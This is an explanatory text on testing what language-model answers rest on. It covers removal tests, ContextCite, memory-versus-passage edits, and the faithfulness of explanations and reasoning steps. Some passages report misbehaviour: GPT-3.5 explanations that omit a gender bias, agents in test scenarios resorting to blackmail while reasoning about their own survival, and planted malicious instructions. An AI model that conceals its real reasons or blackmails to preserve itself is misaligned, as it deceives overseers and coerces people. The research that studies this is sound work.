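The last notice is best if its reasons should tell the applicant what to correct. The middle notice is best if its reasons should by themselves account for as much of the bad score as possible. Suppose the applicant's score is 6 above the limit for approval. Correcting late payments and inquiries would leave the score 0.5 too high, but correcting late payments and credit use would be enough to get the loan.

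Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes support a reference near the passing score but don't determine how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect among factors avoids counting it twice, but naming the factors that would make the most difference better serves the aim of helping applicants improve their records or find errors. A lender that uses Shapley values for its notices therefore has to justify that choice with more than the fact that the values add up correctly.

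## Testing what a language model's answer rests on

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so the tester has to decide what counts as the same answer. One option is to compute the probability of the original response after each removal by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.005, so a threshold such as 0.5 makes no sense. Testers therefore score a short statement from the response or measure the change in log probability.

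The other option is to run the model many times and count how often the original answer recurs. This way, "£20" and "twenty pounds" can count as the same answer, whereas the probability covers only one exact wording. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that companies offering models only through an online interface typically don't provide the probabilities, so counting is often the only choice. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need repeated runs even when the probabilities are available, because different steps can lead to different answers.

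A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and a single token rarely holds a complete fact. Removing whole sentences, documents or facts instead of single tokens takes fewer runs of the model and usually leaves text that reads normally.

### Sampling noise

If a model gives the original answer with probability p, the share of n runs that give it typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin of error is twice that. For a share near 50%, the margin is about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and 10 points with 100. A comparison of two versions of a prompt includes the sampling error of both, so a tester needs about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

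Noise can make an irrelevant input look important. If a model picks each of two options half the time, two batches of 30 answers to the same question will differ by about 10 points on average. A tester should therefore compare the effect of a removal with the difference between two batches from the unchanged prompt. When many sentences are tested, about five of every 100 irrelevant ones will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Greedy searches are especially vulnerable because they choose the version with the most extreme rate at every step, so the tester should check the final set with a fresh batch of runs.

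Turning randomness off avoids the noise but hides most of the information about the model's probabilities. If the probability of a one-word answer falls from 99% to 51%, the model still gives that answer, while a fall from 51% to 49% can change it.

### Four facts about a train fare

Suppose a tester asks a language model what Priya will pay for a train ticket and gives it four facts: the full fare is £40, passengers under 18 pay half, Priya is 17, and Priya goes to secondary school. The model answers £20. The tester runs each version of the prompt 100 times and counts the answer as preserved if at least 50 runs give £20.

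| Facts removed | Runs that give £20 |
|---|---|
| none | 97 |
| fare | 1 |
| half-price rule | 34 |
| age | 88 |
| school | 96 |
| age and school | 6 |
| half-price rule and school | 31 |
| all four | 0 |

The answer depended on the fare and on the half-price rule, because removing either one brings the count below 50. Removing both the age and the school also does this, but removing only one of them doesn't. The subset-minimal flipping sets are {fare}, {rule} and {age, school}. If keeping only two facts never brings the count above 31, the smallest sufficient sets are {fare, rule, age} and {fare, rule, school}.

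The model needed some sign that Priya was under 18, and her being at school was usually enough. A tester who removed only one fact at a time would miss this and report that her age hardly mattered. The fall from 97 to 88 is probably real, since the margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, but the fall from 97 to 96 could easily be chance.

The model still answers £20 in 34 runs without the half-price rule, perhaps because it guesses that children pay half price, as they often do. If the true rate were 34%, a tester who did only ten runs would get £20 in five or more of them 23% of the time, and would then wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the rule.

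The tester should also read the replies that no longer give £20. Without the fare, most of them might be "the prompt doesn't give the full price" rather than another amount. The tester should count these replies separately, because pointing out missing information is different from reaching another answer on the remaining evidence. An instruction to always give a best guess would prevent such replies, but the tester would then need to add it to the full prompt too and run another batch.

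### When the model already knows the answer

If a prompt supplies an encyclopedia article about France and asks for the capital, the model would answer "Paris" even without the article, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. If the model is also monotonic for this prompt, no removal can change the answer, so no flipping set exists. The first test should therefore be to run the question without any of the supplied text. A high score on that test limits what the other tests can find.

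Even if the sufficient set is empty, the model may have taken "Paris" from the article while also being able to answer from memory without it. Similarly, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers.

### Which passages led to the answer?

Many assistants answer from documents that a user supplies or a search engine retrieves. Context attribution means finding the parts of that text that led to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish this from ordinary citation, which points to a source that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the text supports the statement, but the misread sentence still led to it.

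Their method, also called ContextCite, estimates the effect of every sentence from a few random removals:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the supplied text at random, with equal chances.
2. Compute the probability that the model would still write the original statement, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat this with new random choices, for example 32 times in all.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences present.
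5. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets small weights to exactly zero. It can work with few runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs it needs grows with k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. In one example, 32 runs gave an accurate linear model for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those ranked highest by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. ContextCite also identified planted malicious instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

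A linear model can't represent redundancy, however. One fitted to the either-word spam filter's probabilities gives "free" and "prize" a weight of 0.4 each. It predicts a spam probability of 1.1 with both words, 0.7 with one and 0.3 with neither, but the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Fitting a linear model to the both-words filter gives the same two weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out some removals from the fitting and checking how well the linear model predicts them.

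The number of runs can also be too small. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces outputs back through conversations with AI agents, fitted ContextCite to 64 removals per conversation, although one set of conversations had a median of 77 sentences. When there are more unknown weights than measurements, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. LASSO selects one with few nonzero weights, so a weight of zero is weak evidence that a sentence didn't matter.

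Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Suppose a text reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. *Tokengeist* blocks sentences with the attention mask instead of deleting them, but with the sentence about Charlie blocked, "he" can still only refer to John.

Statements in a response can also depend on each other. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that the person is 34, the age follows from the birth year. A test that scores only the age keeps the birth year in the response, so it may find no source for the age in the documents. *Tokengeist* follows such chains by tracing the attribution recursively. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure and with every model it tested.

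#### Estimating every single removal at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token without running the model once per token. The method assigns each token a number, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), that controls how much the token is hidden from the model's attention. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the score changes as each number starts to rise from 0.

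That rate is accurate only near 0, so the method also measures how the rates change when all the dials turn together in random directions. It uses these changes to estimate the part of each token's effect that the rate misses. It then takes the tokens whose estimates are likely to be furthest off, removes them one at a time, and measures their effects exactly.

For an error of about ε, the number of model evaluations grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, however long the prompt is. With ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times a constant factor, while testing every token of a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee assumes that the more complicated parts of the score's response to the dials are small. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current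 standards.

The method takes less compute to estimate leave-one-out importance, but doesn't change what that importance means. If two sentences contain the same fact, the correct leave-one-out importance of each may still be zero.

#### Copies of the same fact

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined two collections of questions about documents with charts and tables. Both collections list where the evidence for each answer is. In one, 19.5% of the test questions had a full copy of a required fact elsewhere in the document. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one.

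Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose listed evidence had copies. They masked only the listed evidence in one test, and both the evidence and every known copy in another. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Model | Listed evidence masked | All known copies masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
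| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap is large for all four models. Masking a single place tests whether the answer depended on that place, and masking every copy of the fact tests whether it depended on the fact, but neither test can show which copy the model used.

GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of the questions with all known copies masked. It may have learned some of the answers in training or inferred them, and the list of copies was probably incomplete. An AI model made the list, and human reviewers found copies in 4 of 30 questions it had marked as having none.

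Testers can use a program to find and check copies. Masking the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking them all. A plain search for the key number or phrase lowered the answer rate at least as much, but it masked three times the area. Masking that much of the page makes it harder to attribute a wrong answer to the missing fact.

#### Memory or the passage?

A tester can find out whether a model takes a fact from the text or from memory by changing the fact instead of removing it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value has followed the text, and one that repeats the original has used its memory. The false value makes the text and the model's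 memory support different answers, whereas deleting a passage weakens the evidence for every possible answer at once.

On their main set of questions, the share of these answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B could have given 220 of its answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 (87%) of these cases. Similarly, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to identify which source a model used, and the classifier assigned 87.1% of answers to the supplied text when memory and the text were each enough. So for models like these, an empty sufficient set is poor evidence that the model didn't use the text.

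The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. Changing a date by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model that normally takes dates from the passage may well not use one that is obviously absurd, so part of the higher rate may be due to the implausibility of the edit.

Leaks also inflated the measured rates. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles. The model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test wrongly counted its answer as memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. When a fact is deleted, it must likewise be gone from headings, captions, file names and the question itself.

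In 25.7% of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the passage's edited value and the one it had memorized, and added that the source seemed wrong. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 0.9% of cases and the smaller Qwen models almost never. A program that only searches for the two values can't classify such a reply, and people also find it hard. Human judges disagreed with the automatic labels on 20 of 116 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, and 15 of those 20 followed the passage but included an objection to it.

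A citation doesn't show that a model answered from the text rather than from memory. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters still cited a passage in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory. Leave-one-out removal of passages also did little to separate answers from memory from answers based on the text, scoring 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on cybersecurity documents to control what the models had learned. They compared the rankings that ContextCite and three other methods gave before training with those they gave afterward. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the right answer still supports it after training. But a model that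 has learned a fact depends less on the passage, so a method that measures this dependence should change its ranking.

They also tried to use the scores to distinguish passages in the training documents from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can have seen a passage in training and still read the answer from the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence against the scores than it may seem.

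Their results before training include a clear case in which the two removal tests disagree. Each question came with six passages, which together raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy. Keeping only the three that the TracLLM method ranked highest preserved the whole gain. Removing those three lost only 44% of it, so the other three must have contained much of the same information.

### Do the stated reasons matter?

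A model's written explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer, or cite something that had no influence. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call the first kind of explanation incomplete and the second unsound. They repeat an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and 70% of the time after the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations often credited skills and age but never gender.

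A tester can check whether an explanation omits an influence by removing everything it doesn't cite and seeing whether the answer changes. The tester can also remove the cited reasons to check whether they affected the answer. If removing one of them alone changes nothing, it may have had no effect or it may be redundant, so the tester must also remove it together with other reasons that support the same answer.

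Luo and colleagues use removal to repair incomplete explanations:

1. A helper model lists the separate pieces of information in the question, such as the candidates' ages and skills.
2. The main model answers the question and explains its answer.
3. The helper deletes every piece of information that the explanation doesn't credit.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

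The procedure changes the answer to fit the stated reasons. If the explanation doesn't mention gender, the final answer can no longer depend on gender. It also can't depend on any legitimate reason that the explanation left out.

The measure was the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is a perfect match. The first test used multiple-choice questions on which an added hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options, had changed the model's answer. The procedure raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57.

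Much of this gain follows from the design. These questions contain just two pieces of information, the hint and the question itself, and the helper deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't cite as a reason. The hint's influence and its mentions then both fall to about zero. The result confirms that the deletion worked, but not that the models became better at describing their reasons. Luo and colleagues prove that another of the paper's measures, the share of influential hints that the explanation cites, reaches 100% by construction.

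A harder test used 100 questions from BBQ, a collection designed to reveal social bias, with 30 responses to each version of a question. The table also includes a combined method, in which the model splits each question into parts and answers them in separate conversations.

| Model | Correlation, untreated | With removal | With the combined method | Omitted influences before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
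| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 | 15 and 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 | 12 and 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 19 and 10 |

The uncertainty ranges of the correlations overlap, so the clearest sign of improvement is that the number of omitted influences fell by about half for two of the models. Qwen3.5-9B didn't benefit because its explanations were less consistent. In 11.4% of cases, two of its explanations for the same question disagreed about whether a given piece of information mattered, compared with 7.7% and 6.2% for the other models. The helper therefore deleted different things on different runs, and the resulting differences between the questions introduced new influences.

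Removing a concept from ordinary prose takes more care than deleting a sentence. The phrase "a gay man" gives both a sexual orientation and a gender, so the helper has instructions to shorten it to "gay" when removing only the gender. The helper must also check the opening sentence, which often repeats details from later in the text. A single "he" left in the nursing question would reveal the gender that the tester thought was gone.

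#### Explanations in another language

Companies often ask for English explanations of decisions about text in other languages. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the evidence a model cites. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, classified texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models copied words from each text as evidence and wrote an explanation, either in the same language or in English. The evidence was always in the original language, so the same removal tests applied to both.

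Instead of the fall in probability, Banerjee and colleagues counted how many predictions changed when they masked the evidence, and how many survived when they masked everything else. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi sentence pairs, which it had to classify as entailment, contradiction or neutral:

| Language of the explanation | Predictions that changed without the evidence | Predictions that survived on the evidence alone |
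|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 71.9% | 25.3% |
| English | 46.1% | 38.7% |

When the explanation was in English, accuracy stayed almost the same, but the predictions depended less on the evidence. English explanations could still look better to a reader. For Bengali, for example, they increased the overlap between the model's evidence and the words people had marked, from 0.375 to 0.507. In hate speech classification, however, they reduced both the overlap and the faithfulness scores.

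Banerjee and colleagues take the higher survival rate and lower rate of change as a sign that the model justified its decision afterwards. The same pattern would appear if the English condition led the model to pick redundant evidence, which other words in the text could replace. The survival rates of 25.3% and 38.7% are also hard to interpret. Random guessing among the three labels would preserve about a third of the predictions, so these rates may mostly reflect how the model reacts to a mostly masked text. The fall from 71.9% to 46.1% is more useful and supports their advice to audit explanations in the language of the input.

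### Do the written reasoning steps matter?

Readers often take a reasoning model's intermediate steps as an account of how it reached its answer. A tester can check that assumption by cutting the steps short, altering them or having the model write them again.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically made a series of temporary guesses and then switched to a stable, confident answer. The switch often happened in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the answer's probability did not change in the later steps. Ending the reasoning at the switch shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

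In the terms of a removal test, the steps up to the switch were sufficient. The later steps may still be useful on other problems, since a step that only confirms a correct calculation in one problem could catch a mistake in another. The small loss in performance suggests that the later steps rarely corrected mistakes on the tasks in this study.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) alters the numbers in a reasoning step by small random amounts, then asks for the final result. It does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. The first test shows whether the answer depended on this step, and the second shows whether a correct version of the step can support the answer without the earlier ones. The paper calls a step decorative if it has minimal effect on the prediction. However, a model may correct "12 × 4 = 49" to 48 without writing the correction down,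 and the step would then look decorative even if the model had relied on it.

A model that continues writing after an edit can also put the deleted step back. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) addresses this by resampling, which means having the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning many times from a chosen point. A sentence's resilience is the number of resamples needed to remove its content. Its effect is the change in the output once that content is completely absent. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations reach the original answer with a sentence in place, and 50 of 100 do when its content never appears. The sentence then raises the rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. Testing a hundred sentences this way would take at least about 10,000 continuations.

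Resampling also keeps the text close to what the model would normally write. In decision-making tasks, hand-edited sentences had smaller and less stable effects than resampled ones. In scenarios where an AI agent could resort to blackmail, sentences about its own survival had little effect on whether it did, although someone reading the reasoning might have taken them for the motive.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to compare kinds of sentences in two reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty mattered more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. The experiment by Singh and Hakkani-Tür seems to conflict with this, since greedy removal kept equations and symbols longer than most other text, but the model in that experiment could not rewrite what the search had deleted. With resampling, the model can redo a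 calculation and get the same result, while a different plan may lead it to a different answer.
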